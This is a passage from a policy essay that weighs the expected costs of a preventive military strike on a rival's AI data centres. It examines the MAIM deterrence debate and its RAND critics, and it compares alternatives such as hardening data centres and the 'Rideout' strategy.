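| A decisive lead is three times as bad as a war | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| There was already a 15% chance of war without a strike | 10 | 5 | Yes |
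| Peaceful measures alone would cut the rival's chance to 24% | 4 | 20 | No |
| The rival tries harder after the strike, and its chance ends up at 35% | −5 | 20 | No |

If a rival's decisive lead and a war would be equally bad, a strike is justified only if it reduces the chance of the lead by more than it raises the chance of war. Here, the chance of war would have to be below 10%, or the strike would have to cut the rival's chance of a decisive lead by more than 20 percentage points. Without either change, the strike is justified only if a decisive lead would be more than twice as bad as a war.

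Yudkowsky's argument depends on that last comparison, since human extinction would be far worse than a nuclear war that left survivors. If extinction were ten times as bad, a fall of just over two percentage points would justify a 20% chance of war. But the fall would have to be in the chance that anyone, including the attacker, builds superintelligence. Bombing one country's data centres while building the same thing at home would not achieve this.

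Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. People who favour strikes could make good use of this argument. If the race already makes war fairly likely, a government should count only the risk that a strike adds. This is a fair point, but a strike could also bring a war forward or make it larger. A government that uses the argument also has to show that its estimate of the existing risk is not just an excuse for attacking.

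The last two rows are the most awkward for a government that wants to strike. It should compare a strike with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Better security at American laboratories and tighter controls on chip sales would also reduce China's chance of a decisive lead, with much less risk of war. Saddam Hussein's reaction to the bombing of Osirak suggests that a strike could even raise China's chance in the long run. In that case the gain would be negative, and the attack would be unjustified even if it carried no risk of war.

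Other harms could reverse a result that narrowly favours a strike. With a 5% chance of war, for example, the strike's benefit is 5 more than the harm already counted, so other harms totalling more than 5 would make it a mistake. These could include deaths at the sites, disruption to hospitals and banks that rent the same computers, sanctions, and the end of talks on AI safety.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well. The hardest to estimate is probably how much a strike would reduce the rival's chance of a decisive lead, because the length of the delay is not enough to determine it. A one-year delay could remove almost all the danger if the attacker was about to gain a secure lead of its own, but almost none if the rival could catch up later.

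### What the delay is for

The value of a delay depends on what the attacker does with it. Suppose an American strike would set China back by a year.

If Washington wants to win a race with China, delaying China by a year helps only if China would otherwise have won. On benchmarks, American developers appear to be about seven months ahead, so they would normally win without a strike. The extra year matters if China is about to make a sudden leap, but people outside China might not learn of it in time to strike.

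If the aim is to make AI safer, the year's delay is useful only if American developers slow down too. With a lead of 19 months instead of seven, they could stop for a year to work on safety and still be seven months ahead, though their lead would then be no bigger than before the strike. If they use the whole lead to reach superintelligence as soon as possible, the world gets no extra time. The strike could also make things worse, because a frightened Chinese government might rebuild in secret and skip safety tests to catch up.

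Delaney similarly compares a joint slowdown with an American race. He values the slowdown by multiplying the chance of solving alignment (making an AI do what people intend) by the value of a future that the United States shares with China. He values the race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment in less time by the value of a future that the United States dominates. Delaney does not say whether a long pause is worth some risk of war. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without one might accept that risk, but someone who thinks alignment is easy, or that a nuclear war would be worse than almost anything else, would not.

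If the aim is to bargain, the delay gives both governments time to talk, and the strike shows that the attacker is serious. But the strike also gives China reasons not to sign an agreement. China would be negotiating under the threat of another attack, and it would suspect that the United States would use inspections to choose targets. Iran's refusal to let inspectors return to its enrichment sites suggests that the problem is real. A year might also be too short to agree on how to verify a ban, let alone build the equipment needed to do it.

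A government therefore gains more bargaining power from threatening a strike than from carrying it out. After a strike, the other side has already suffered much of the damage and has less left to protect by making concessions.

### Can the threat do the work?

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt it would work as well as nuclear deterrence. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable and argue that MAIM clearly fails four and may fail the other three.

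Their best-known objection concerns "red lines", the actions that would trigger a response. AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single unmistakable event, so China might never find the right moment to object as the United States moved towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI research that runs entirely without humans is a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it must be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat.

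The reply is partly convincing, because vague threats do deter some attacks. But since the line was proposed, it has become harder to tell when it has been crossed. AI now does much of the research at leading developers, and an outsider would struggle to tell when it went from doing nearly all of the research to doing all of it.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a threatened state can make threats of its own. China might decide that sabotaging an American project was not worth the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project when it becomes dangerous rather than waiting to be attacked. That is true, but it does not address the critics' worry that the threat of retaliation by the victim would deter the saboteur.

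Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the victim does not have to know who was responsible. A developer may hesitate to start a dangerous project if it expects sabotage from anyone. This is reasonable for hidden sabotage. However, they also want early sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line, and a signal is of little use if the receiver cannot tell who sent it.

Other RAND analysts, led by Iskander Rehman, argue that the threat of sabotage may not stop a determined state. Giving up its project would leave it no better off than losing the project to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a state would still have to pay for protection, and might choose less alarming research methods to avoid an attack.

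Mazarr, who worked with Rehman on that critique, is more worried about accidents. If each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and stands ready to attack, a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger would be greater without agreed rules about how to escalate. Both views could be right, because rules would help two governments already determined to sabotage each other, but would do more harm than good for governments that had not yet considered sabotage.

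### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack under three headings, each of which changes a different part of the test as the attacker sees it. "Protect and preempt" reduces what a strike would achieve, by hardening, hiding and duplicating data centres or by weakening the rival's forces before they can attack. "Threaten and respond" increases the harm the rival expects to suffer if it attacks, by promising retaliation. "Reassure and reward" makes the rival less afraid of what will happen if it does not attack, for instance by sharing technology or being open about what the AI is for.

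These methods can conflict. A country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it also helps the other side. Attacking the enemy's forces first, which Mueller includes under protection, is itself a preventive strike and could start the war it was meant to avoid. He recommends beginning with the measures that conflict least, such as removing obvious weak points, getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, and talking to China about shared risks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, which may be difficult because AI companies have good reasons to exaggerate when seeking investors.

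*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The proposal draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that can survive its rival getting ahead has less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to attack.

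Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not expect the promise to be enough on its own, so he would combine it with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a large effort to protect the rest of society from AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through many small advances, so that no single moment will give one country total dominance.

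The disagreement between RAND and MAIM's proponents depends largely on whether AI progress will be gradual. If it is, a country can safely let a rival protect its data centres, because there will be time to respond to whatever the rival builds. If AI that improves itself could give the rival a decisive lead within months, protecting those data centres would remove the only means of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily defended race would invite panic. A rival might even attack before the new defences were ready.

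Rideout is still the better choice for a government that mainly fears China, since it reduces the danger from a Chinese lead without starting a war. It offers much less to people who share Yudkowsky's fear, because a country cannot protect itself this way from a superintelligence that nobody controls.
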